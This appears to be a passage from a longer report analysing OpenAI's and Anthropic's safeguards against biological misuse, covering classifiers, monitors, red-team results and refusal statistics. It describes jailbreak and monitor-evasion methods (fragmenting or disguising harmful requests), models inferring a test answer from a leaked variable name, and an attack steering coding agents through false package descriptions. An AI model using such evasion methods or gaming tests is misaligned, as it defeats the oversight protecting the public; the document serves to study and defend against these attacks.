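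OpenAI then divided the process of making a weapon into stages and looked for critical steps. A step was critical if failing at it would seriously delay an attacker or make them give up, several kinds of attacker would need it, and AI could make a large difference to it. OpenAI published these criteria but kept the steps private.

OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently for weeks or months. One dangerous answer would rarely be enough, because the attacker would run into new problems and need more help. A long process gives the company many chances to notice. If someone sends 200 dangerous requests, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of drawing a reviewer's attention, the chance of going unnoticed is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent.

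However, the requests may not be independent, because a jailbreak that hides one request from the monitors may well hide the next 199. An attacker could also spread requests over several accounts or take over someone else's account. OpenAI's main concern was therefore universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.

A few months earlier, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had similarly argued in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model gives a non-expert significant help only if it is reliable, works for the vast majority of the questions that come up, and gives specific and correct detail. Reliability matters because a non-expert usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Unlike a trick that works for only one question, a universal jailbreak could meet all of these conditions.

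The threat model rests on assumptions about what attackers want and what else is available to them. OpenAI said it would revisit these assumptions if, for example, the number or regulation of cloud laboratories changed. These laboratories run experiments for remote customers, so they might make up for some of the practical skill a novice lacks.

### Three categories of biological help

OpenAI turned the threat model into a taxonomy, a set of categories that it uses to train the model, run its monitors and find accounts to review. The table shows the most important categories and the behaviour OpenAI wants in each.

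| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users | Users with trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent | No detailed, actionable help | Detailed help |
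| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly equip someone for laboratory or computational work | An answer | An answer |

The categories depend mostly on what the help would allow someone to do. Giving a student a general explanation of how live vaccines produce immunity is low-risk. Helping a scientist grow the virus for such a vaccine is high-risk, and OpenAI's definition explicitly includes vaccine research. Anthropic uses live vaccines as an example of the same problem, since making one involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Ignoring the stated purpose puts legitimate scientists at a disadvantage, but a monitor can't check whether that purpose is true.

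Drugs derived from toxins are harder to classify. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure medicine, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Toxins do not replicate, so such research falls outside the literal wording of OpenAI's high-risk category. But by September 2026, OpenAI's restrictions on dual-use help covered improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, so either OpenAI had expanded the category or its public summary had always been incomplete.

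The wording can also be too broad. Taken literally, it covers a baker who asks how to revive a sourdough starter, because yeast is a living thing that replicates. OpenAI presumably means "biological agent" in the narrower sense of something that could cause disease, and a well-designed monitor would apply that definition. Research on harmless bacteria raises a more serious version of the problem, because many of the techniques also work on dangerous bacteria.

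Even a request that counts as weaponization can have a legitimate purpose. OpenAI's examples of weaponization include help with hiding an order from companies that screen DNA purchases for dangerous sequences. People who test this screening are among the few with a good reason to ask for such help. SecureBio measures how well AI models can evade the screening, using versions without the usual refusals. OpenAI blocks weaponization requests even from customers with trusted access, so testers need a separate arrangement.

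*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse the right biology requests, reports that developers commonly either refuse broad areas of biology, which blocks useful science, or take a more permissive approach, which may leave the most dangerous knowledge unprotected. OpenAI tries to find a middle ground with its taxonomy, which leaves general science open and restricts practical help. OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about where the boundary belongs, and says its policy is more likely to refuse something harmless than to allow something dangerous.

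### OpenAI's layers of defence

A graduate student with an ordinary account might ask ChatGPT agent why a virus is growing poorly in an experiment and ask it to write a corrected protocol. This would be high-risk dual-use help, which OpenAI has several ways to withhold.

OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse all requests for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It can still answer in general terms, such as by explaining why experiments of this kind often fail. Refusals may not hold people back for long. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that they were often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, perhaps because someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. A developer could hardly give wrong answers on purpose, since honest researchers would get them too.

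If the student finds a jailbreak and the model starts to help, the request still has to get past two monitors. The first is a fast classifier that decides only whether the content is about biology and sends anything that is to the second, a slower reasoning model. The second monitor never sees what the classifier misses, so OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95 percent of biology-related content, even though it then also passes on some conversations about other subjects.

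The reasoning monitor determines which category of the taxonomy, if any, a response falls into and whether the user may see it. The two monitors check all of the agent's traffic at several points: the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and its final output. An agent could use its tools to write the student's protocol into a file and then report only that it had finished, so checking the final output alone, which might be enough for a chatbot, would miss the protocol.

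The biology monitor has to block help that the user clearly wants, whereas auto-review and auto mode, which guard against prompt injection, mainly check whether the user authorised an action.

OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to find and ban users who are trying to create a biological threat. It takes measures against banned users who return under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. If dangerous help gets past the monitors, OpenAI relies on these reviews to catch the user before that help leads to severe harm. This is plausible only because creating a biological threat takes so long.

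Some jailbreaks will work anyway, so OpenAI set up a process for repairing its safeguards quickly. It looks for new jailbreaks on social media, in its own traffic and through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. A response team checks that a jailbreak is reproducible and that the safeguards missed it. The team can then patch the monitors, update the policy and tests, or recommend retraining the model. OpenAI selects the bounty's participants, who must get through a "ladder" of several steps with a single jailbreak strategy, because the programme is designed to find universal jailbreaks rather than isolated lapses.

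The graduate student's best legitimate option is trusted access. In July 2025, OpenAI was building a programme that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the agent. It planned to consider each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. By September 2026, OpenAI was running Trusted Access for Biology Research, which is for organisations, so the student's university or company would have to apply. An institution can show much more easily than an individual that it has a suitable laboratory and people responsible for safety, but the programme does little for capable researchers who don't belong to one.

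### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, two months before OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets AI Safety Levels, which are standards of protection for models with increasingly dangerous abilities. ASL-3, the third level, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model to have these protections, although Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them.

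Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. OpenAI reached the same result by judging one particular model. Anthropic's general rule leaves less room to wait for proof when a launch is close, though someone still has to decide how far below the threshold is far enough. Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards, since it expected to find and fix problems once they were in use.

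ASL-3 covers theft as well as misuse, because a thief could run a stolen model without any of the monitors. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. The model is so large that copying it out under this limit would give Anthropic time to notice.

Anthropic deliberately limited its misuse protections to preventing extended help with weapon-making that goes beyond what people could already do without language models. It was not trying to stop someone from extracting a single widely available fact, or to defend against jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. At first, the new classifiers covered only biological weapons.

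Anthropic's other measures resemble OpenAI's. More powerful classifiers scan conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, and outside firms monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When Anthropic learns of one, it can use a language model to write many variations and retrain a classifier on them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. Anthropic also gives some users access to models whose output these classifiers do not restrict.

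Reviewing ASL-3 later, Anthropic judged that it had proved feasible, and noted that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons.

### Constitutional classifiers

The central part of ASL-3 is a kind of monitor that Anthropic calls a constitutional classifier. The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what content to allow and restrict. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but restrict help with acquiring certain chemicals. The version for Claude Opus 4 also had a middle category for uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to weapons, much like OpenAI's dual-use categories.

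To train a classifier on the rules, Anthropic has a helpful-only model write large numbers of requests and responses that fit each rule. It then translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. It also adds harmless text to the training data to reduce false alarms. When Anthropic discovers a new threat, it can change the rules and generate new training data instead of collecting real examples.

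The original system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier has to work while the user is reading, because the system cannot take back words that have already appeared on the screen. After each token *k*, it estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ),

where *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens so far and *y* is 1 if the complete response would be harmful. The system stops the response as soon as this estimate passes a set threshold. A response could begin with harmless background and become dangerous only in its fourth paragraph, so the classifier has to learn which beginnings tend to lead to harmful endings.

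In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing on an early prototype, no outside tester found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of Anthropic's forbidden questions. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks, of which the protected model refused over 95 percent, but they did not repeat the 3,000 hours of human testing, so the result against human attackers applies only to the prototype.

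*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which did not see the question. The paper's solution is an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the response together with the preceding conversation.

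Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate. This is fairly weak evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

The exchange classifier also cost about 50 percent more to run. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by using a cheap classifier to screen all traffic and send only about 10 percent of it to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can have a high rate of false alarms because flagged traffic gets a second check instead of being refused. OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor divide the work in a similar way.

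They then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which, like the probes in auto mode, reads the model's internal values. At each token, it takes a list of these values, ψ, and calculates

*p* = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are weights learned in training and the function σ turns the result into a probability. This takes almost no extra computing power, because the model has already computed the internal values. One odd token could set off a false alarm, so in training the probe's scores are averages over several neighbouring tokens. If the probe raises an alarm, a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The two pick up partly different signals, so together they do better than either alone.

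The final system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the first exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. During more than 1,700 hours of testing across the new systems, no attack on the final one got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

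Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguising attacks to graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. A novice who can't spot errors would gain much less from the weakened model. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that weakens the model less.

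### Biology on the Fable models

Anthropic designed ASL-3 around people with basic training and known weapons, but by June 2026 it was also worried about experts and new weapons. It now uses two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

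Anthropic treats Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest sign that it might be close came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Three teams of each kind are too few to show that the model made specialist knowledge unnecessary, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's concern that AI could help ordinary biologists do the work of rare specialists.

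This led Anthropic to add much broader classifiers to Fable 5, alongside the existing ones for weapons. At launch, the new classifiers blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to an older model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate many legitimate users, but chose it because refining the classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

In the August 2026 update that made these interruptions rarer, Anthropic rewrote the constitution's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 can now explain a patient's test results or help a student with biology homework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

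The boundary is therefore in roughly the same place as OpenAI's, between general knowledge and professional research. OpenAI trains ChatGPT agent to keep its answer general when a question crosses that boundary, whereas Fable 5 passes the whole question to Opus 5, a less capable model. A vaccine researcher may get more practical help from Opus 5 than from a general answer, though Opus 5 has its own safeguards.

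Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 did not reach CB-2 but kept the broad classifiers on it anyway. It relaxes them for vetted users through its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply through the program to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default, as with Fable 5, so checks continue after approval.

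### What changed by GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI still begins its defences for GPT-6 Astra with refusals and two monitors, but it has changed how they work together. It trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers and offline checks so that they make different mistakes. If all of them learned from the same examples, a request unlike those examples might get past every layer. Separate training makes this less likely, but it cannot help when the taxonomy itself puts a dangerous request in the wrong category, because a monitor that applies the taxonomy correctly would let the request through.

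Like Anthropic, OpenAI now uses classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For higher-risk uses, if this activity suggests that Astra is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the response while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI first used this method with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it must retrain the classifiers for each model because the internal patterns differ. Similar classifiers also help identify conversations about biology. A conversation goes to the reasoning monitor if either these classifiers or the older topic classifiers flag it.

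As in cybersecurity, OpenAI can turn on a stricter boundary for biology in high-risk settings. Astra then gives only safe answers to a wider range of dual-use questions.

Account enforcement has become more gradual too. In 2025, OpenAI mostly described bans. Now, before it suspends anyone, it can add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or remove access to the most advanced biology abilities. This suits dual-use work better, because the graduate student with the failing experiment might trigger several alerts without bad intent. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

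The next threshold in biology is the Critical level, which concerns experts pursuing new pathogens, much like Anthropic's CB-2. To prepare for this level, OpenAI is developing four scenarios of how such misuse might happen. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to identify where AI could help most, from creative ideas and design to laboratory automation. The workshop added to the list of safeguards OpenAI is considering.

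OpenAI introduced four tests to judge how close Astra is. They use harmless stand-ins for dangerous design work, and each has its own scale. The table gives the better result where OpenAI tested both Astra and a helpful-only version.

| Test | Astra's best result | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
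| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed every threshold, and on the gene-therapy test it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. The thresholds are uncertain. For the last three tests, OpenAI based the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and said it was difficult to know where to set them. A model could also be dangerous in a way that none of the four tests measures.

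Such tests are also hard to design because the test software can accidentally reveal information about the answers. In an older test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of its models had inferred that there was only one, because a variable name in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

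## Testing the biological safeguards

OpenAI relied on safeguards to justify releasing ChatGPT agent, because it no longer claimed that the model was too weak to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI tested the model's refusals and its two monitors separately, and had outside experts attack early versions of the whole product.

### How each layer scored

OpenAI tested the refusals on two sets of prompts. The first came from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who were trying to get help with weapons or detailed dual-use advice. The second was a filtered sample resembling real traffic, mostly dual-use and weaponization requests. A response counted as safe if the model refused or kept its answer general.

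| Layer | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Expert red teamers' prompts | 87.9% safe |
| Refusals | Filtered sample resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe |
| Topic classifier | Biology and other conversations | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult biology cases | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

The older o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High capability, scored 77.9 and 90.5 percent on the two refusal tests. ChatGPT agent therefore gave a little over half as many unsafe responses as o4-mini on the first test and a third as many on the second.

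About a quarter of what the topic classifier flagged was not about biology, but these mistakes only trigger a second check. The reasoning monitor's false positives block legitimate answers, and 35 percent of what it flagged in the test was acceptable.

That test was deliberately hard, with jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and requests close to the line between high-risk and low-risk dual use, so the monitor would probably do better on typical requests. The topic classifier's test was easier and used ordinary traffic with automatically generated labels.

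### Multiplying the layers

A dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model gives it and the monitors fail to stop it. To stop it, the topic classifier has to pass it on and the reasoning monitor has to recognise it, which happens 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80 percent, of the time. For the expert prompts, the share that gets through every layer would be

0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4 percent. The same calculation for the filtered sample gives 0.6 percent.

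These figures illustrate how layers combine, but nobody measured them. Each number in the formula comes from a different test set, and the layers may miss the same requests, as with auto mode's two checks. Depending on how much the failures overlap, which the separate scores don't show, the monitors could stop anywhere from none of the 12.1 percent of unsafe answers (complete overlap) to all of them (no overlap).

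Results for a later model suggest that such overlap is real. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its monitoring system caught 87.7 percent of high-risk biology prompts, 89.7 percent of high-risk responses and 94.8 percent overall. If "overall" means that the system caught the prompt, the response or both, independent failures would have given

1 − 0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 98.7 percent.

The system missed 5.2 percent of cases, about four times as many as expected if misses at the two points were independent. If it missed a conversation at one point, it was more likely to miss it at the other.

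The 2.4 percent figure also describes separate requests. At that rate, an attacker would need about 420 requests on average to get ten particular answers. With a universal jailbreak that worked most of the time, the attacker might need only a dozen or so. The average failure rate therefore matters less than how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, and the red teams tried to find one.

### What the red teams found

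OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red teamers, all with relevant doctorates, and gave them a pre-release version of the product with early versions of the monitors. Each tester chose a scoring guide based on part of the threat model and tried to score as high as possible. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious.

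Of these 179 submissions, 16 (about 9 percent) scored above OpenAI's internal risk threshold. This is not an attack success rate, because the testers chose what to submit and OpenAI did not report how many attempts they made. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many fell into each group. The difference matters because the monitors cannot catch dangerous content that the policy allows.

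FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the layers but not all. This supports having several layers. But FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so an attack that defeated this monitoring might defeat the whole system. It still thought this was better than checking only the final answer, since the agent's reasoning can reveal what a request is for. FAR.AI concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way.

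OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute more help, including the policy text and the reasoning monitors' chains of thought, which are the written reasoning behind their decisions. The institute first tested OpenAI's earlier model o3 with an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing.

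Ordinary attackers without this inside information would probably have taken longer to find the same attacks. But patching seven attacks does not show that an eighth would be hard to find. If the institute had found fewer attacks in each round, and eventually none, that would suggest it was running out of ideas, but OpenAI published only the total.

OpenAI also used the red teaming to test its account reviews. It sent two days of the testers' traffic through the review process, which put every active tester in the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. The testers were easy to spot because they were attacking the biological safeguards intensively. Someone who mixed a few dangerous requests a week with ordinary work would be harder to identify. Because the test covered only red teamers, it also could not show how many innocent biologists the process would ban.

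### The novice study

Red teamers are skilled at attacking AI systems, but the High capability threshold is about novices, so OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, helped people without a biology background answer questions about making a biological weapon. It first tried the method on experienced red teamers without a biosafety background, then hired contractors trained in other scientific and technical fields.

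After at least a day to get used to the agent, each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with access to search engines but no language model. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other about anthrax. Each had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and graders gave partial credit for specificity and completeness.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
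|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. People with the agent scored 5.8 points higher on abrin and 0.9 points lower on anthrax. Combining the intervals gives a plausible range for the difference of about −3 to 15 points on abrin and −13 to 11 on anthrax, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

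OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined using Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average with the agent − average without it) / standard deviation of the scores.

It set the benchmark at an effect size of *d* = 0.6. Judging from the published intervals, the standard deviations were about 23 points for abrin and 27 for anthrax, so the agent would have had to raise scores by about 14 and 16 points to reach the benchmark. The observed effect sizes were about 0.25 for abrin and slightly below zero for anthrax.

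The test found no significant evidence that the effect was greater than 0.6 on either quiz (*p* = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). A very small study could also miss a large effect, but *p*-values this close to 1 are evidence against one. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would give *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, so the evidence is borderline for abrin and fairly strong for anthrax.

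The study is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. A gain of five or ten points would be consistent with both results. Judging by the sample sizes, most people who took the abrin quiz with the agent had probably taken the anthrax quiz without it, and vice versa. If so, each row of the table compares two different groups, and one group may have been better at the quizzes. Averaging the two differences largely cancels this out and gives a gain of about 2.5 points, still with a wide margin of error.

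The reason the agent helped so little is also unclear. The safeguards may have blocked the useful answers, search engines may have been nearly as good, or an hour may have been too short to benefit from the agent. A third group using a version without safeguards would have helped distinguish these explanations. The later study of novices on computer-based biology tasks found large gains from language models, so the small effect here does not establish how much such models can help beginners in general.

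The quizzes measured only written answers, and a novice with a good written plan could still fail in the laboratory. On the other hand, OpenAI's experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying, and the average score of contractors who had an hour each is weak evidence of what such a person could achieve in three months.

### Refusals from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since reported refusal scores for several models on what appears to be the same test. The table combines figures from the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards. The scores cover only the models' own responses, without the monitors.

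| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals, but the share of unsafe dual-use responses roughly doubled. Astra avoided most of this trade-off. It gave unsafe responses to 0.2 percent of severe requests and 3.0 percent of dual-use requests, compared with 5.7 and 8.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 2.2 percent of harmless requests, up from 1.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

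Laboratory scientists, such as virologists, may encounter far more refusals than the 2.2 percent figure suggests. In a separate test of Astra's abilities, OpenAI asked it 156 questions about fixing mistakes in experts' own laboratory protocols. Astra scored 48.4 percent, or 63.5 percent if refusals counted as correct, so it must have refused about 15 percent of the questions. Many of these refusals were presumably intended, since OpenAI's policy restricts some kinds of laboratory troubleshooting for ordinary users.

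High scores on direct requests also do not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Astra and GPT-6 Sol both scored 99.8 percent on direct severe requests. In the biology part of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, Astra withheld unsafe help in 98.2 percent of severe attacks and 97.3 percent of high-risk ones, while GPT-6 Sol withheld it in 81.3 percent of severe attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.3 percent on the severe attacks. Like the cybersecurity test, this one makes older models look weaker than they are. But the result shows why the monitors are needed, because when a jailbreak works this well against the model, nearly all the protection has to come from the other layers.

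### Outside tests of the newer models

SecureBio, the nonprofit that had helped assess ChatGPT agent, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version without refusals usually found a way to evade one commercial system for screening DNA orders, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. With OpenAI's content filters off, the version intended for release still refused the task outright, but it sometimes included potentially hazardous information in answers to other questions.

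After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards with its BioTIER benchmark. Sol answered 99 percent of the harmless requests and refused 66 percent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90 percent of the high-risk requests. Astra later refused 82.9 percent of the high-risk requests, closing much of the gap with the best models. It answered 95.3 percent of the harmless requests, so it refused nearly five times as many of them as Sol did.

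These refusal rates are well below those in OpenAI's own tests. One likely reason is that SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about what a model should refuse. For example, OpenAI allows general explanations, and SecureBio may have counted some of them as answers a model should refuse to give. SecureBio also noted that Sol's answers varied a lot in risk. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that Astra is stricter than Sol, but 17.1 percent is not the share of dangerous requests for which Astra gives dangerous help.

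There is less evidence that the monitors improved. OpenAI found that the reasoning monitors for GPT-5.6 and Astra both performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.6's 94.8 percent recall is not directly comparable with the 80 percent implied by ChatGPT agent's separate scores, because the tests used different examples. The complete system may have improved even if the reasoning monitor did not, since OpenAI has made other changes around it, such as adding classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

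OpenAI also tested Astra and its safeguards together by replaying old jailbreaks, varying them and searching automatically for new ones. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. OpenAI found no material decline in resistance to the old jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see which layer had blocked an attack, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

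To count as severe, a jailbreak had to unlock a meaningful amount of forbidden help without making the model much less capable. The organisations may therefore have found lesser jailbreaks. OpenAI described its measurements of lost capability only for cybersecurity, so the result is less informative about biology.

Anthropic's human testing of its newer classifiers took more than 1,700 hours, compared with 40 for FAR.AI's testing, and no attack on the final system fully answered all eight target questions. But those hours covered several versions of the classifiers, and an attack that fully answered only six of the questions would not have counted as a success, though six answers might be valuable to someone who could find the other two elsewhere.

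### Were the safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In July 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find an unknown universal jailbreak after ChatGPT agent's release. It argued that the risk was low enough because finding one would be difficult, people who tried to get dangerous biological help might be banned, and OpenAI expected to discover and fix jailbreaks that became public.

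AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review published the week after the launch, challenged the first two reasons. It said OpenAI was arguing for the first time that a model was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities, so the evidence had to support more than before. According to the review, the scores of 88 and 97 percent for refusals and 84 percent for the monitor showed that the safeguards were moderately robust, but sophisticated users might get past them more often than the test prompts did.

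According to AI Lab Watch, the weakest assumption was that users could not jailbreak the system persistently. The red teams had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, which left it unclear how hard it would be to find more. AI Lab Watch also doubted that bans would work, because people could use several accounts.

OpenAI's card partly addresses the point about accounts by describing measures to stop banned users from returning. But OpenAI tested only whether it could identify and ban red teamers, not whether it would recognise one who returned under another name. The third reason also has a gap, because a bug bounty and social media monitoring can uncover jailbreaks that people share, but an attacker planning a biological weapon has a strong reason to keep one secret. OpenAI would then have to detect the jailbreak in its own traffic, where a good one might also hide the request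 from the monitors.

OpenAI also considered some smaller risks. A user might briefly see forbidden information in the agent's visible steps before the system blocked the final answer, but OpenAI thought this information was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. A user might also collect harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions and combine them. OpenAI considered this risk low because the novices in its study had gained little. The study is weak support for that conclusion, because the novices had 60 minutes to answer a quiz and little opportunity to build up information as a user could over weeks.

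Later testing in cybersecurity supports the reviewer's main doubt. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours, and expected to find similar ones with more testing. As with ChatGPT agent, the institute had inside information. OpenAI uses the same basic monitoring design for both subjects. The system's recall was 80.6 percent for cybersecurity and 94.8 percent for biology, so biological jailbreaks may be harder to find. Still, the institute's results show that this kind of system can fail against skilled attackers even after several rounds of repairs.

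OpenAI's claims about its safeguards have become more modest. In July 2025, it said they supported the claim that "users cannot cause severe harm" in the ways its threat model described. By September 2026, it thought any model of this kind was likely to have some universal jailbreaks, and it aimed to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It now says refusals, blocks and bans create "meaningful friction" for attackers.

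This claim is more realistic and better supported by the evidence. In nearly every test, the safeguards stopped most attempts, and the attacks that succeeded generally took skill, inside information or both. Whether this makes misuse difficult enough depends on how long a capable attacker would need to find a working jailbreak, and how long they could use it before OpenAI noticed. The tests of ChatGPT agent didn't measure either, but OpenAI could estimate both by giving skilled testers ordinary accounts and no inside information, and not telling its reviewers which accounts the testers were using.

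## Threats the safeguards leave uncovered

Most published tests measure how often a safeguard stops what its developer has already forbidden, such as leaking a password or explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. But an agent can also cause harm while doing only what its user allowed, and a user can assemble something harmful from individually harmless answers. Other threats come from long, multi-step tasks, from messages from other agents, and from products and models that lack these safeguards.

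### Harm without a forbidden action

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add a library for handling database connections, and the agent finds two in a public registry. The publisher of the worse library falsely claims in its description that the maintainers of the better one have abandoned it. The agent relies on this claim and installs the worse library. The description contains no instruction, and the programmer did ask the agent to install a library.

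In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested this attack on 72 pairs of packages from four registries. Their main test agent chose the attacker's package every time. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7 percent of decisions, with rates from zero to nearly 100 percent depending on the model.

The researchers read twelve published defences and concluded that none could distinguish the false claim from ordinary marketing. Some defences, including CaMeL, check where text came from, and this description came from the expected source, the registry. Others measure how much outside text affected the decision, but an agent can't choose between two packages without relying on their registry descriptions. The rest check whether the action serves the user's goal, which installing a library does. Auto mode's reviewer would probably allow the installation for the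 same reason.

Telling the agent who wrote each description did not help. The agent repeated that the claim came from a competitor but relied on it anyway, choosing the attacker's package in all 72 cases. A valid digital signature reduced this only to 69. In half of its replies, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although a signature proves only who published the package, not whether the publisher is honest about its rivals.

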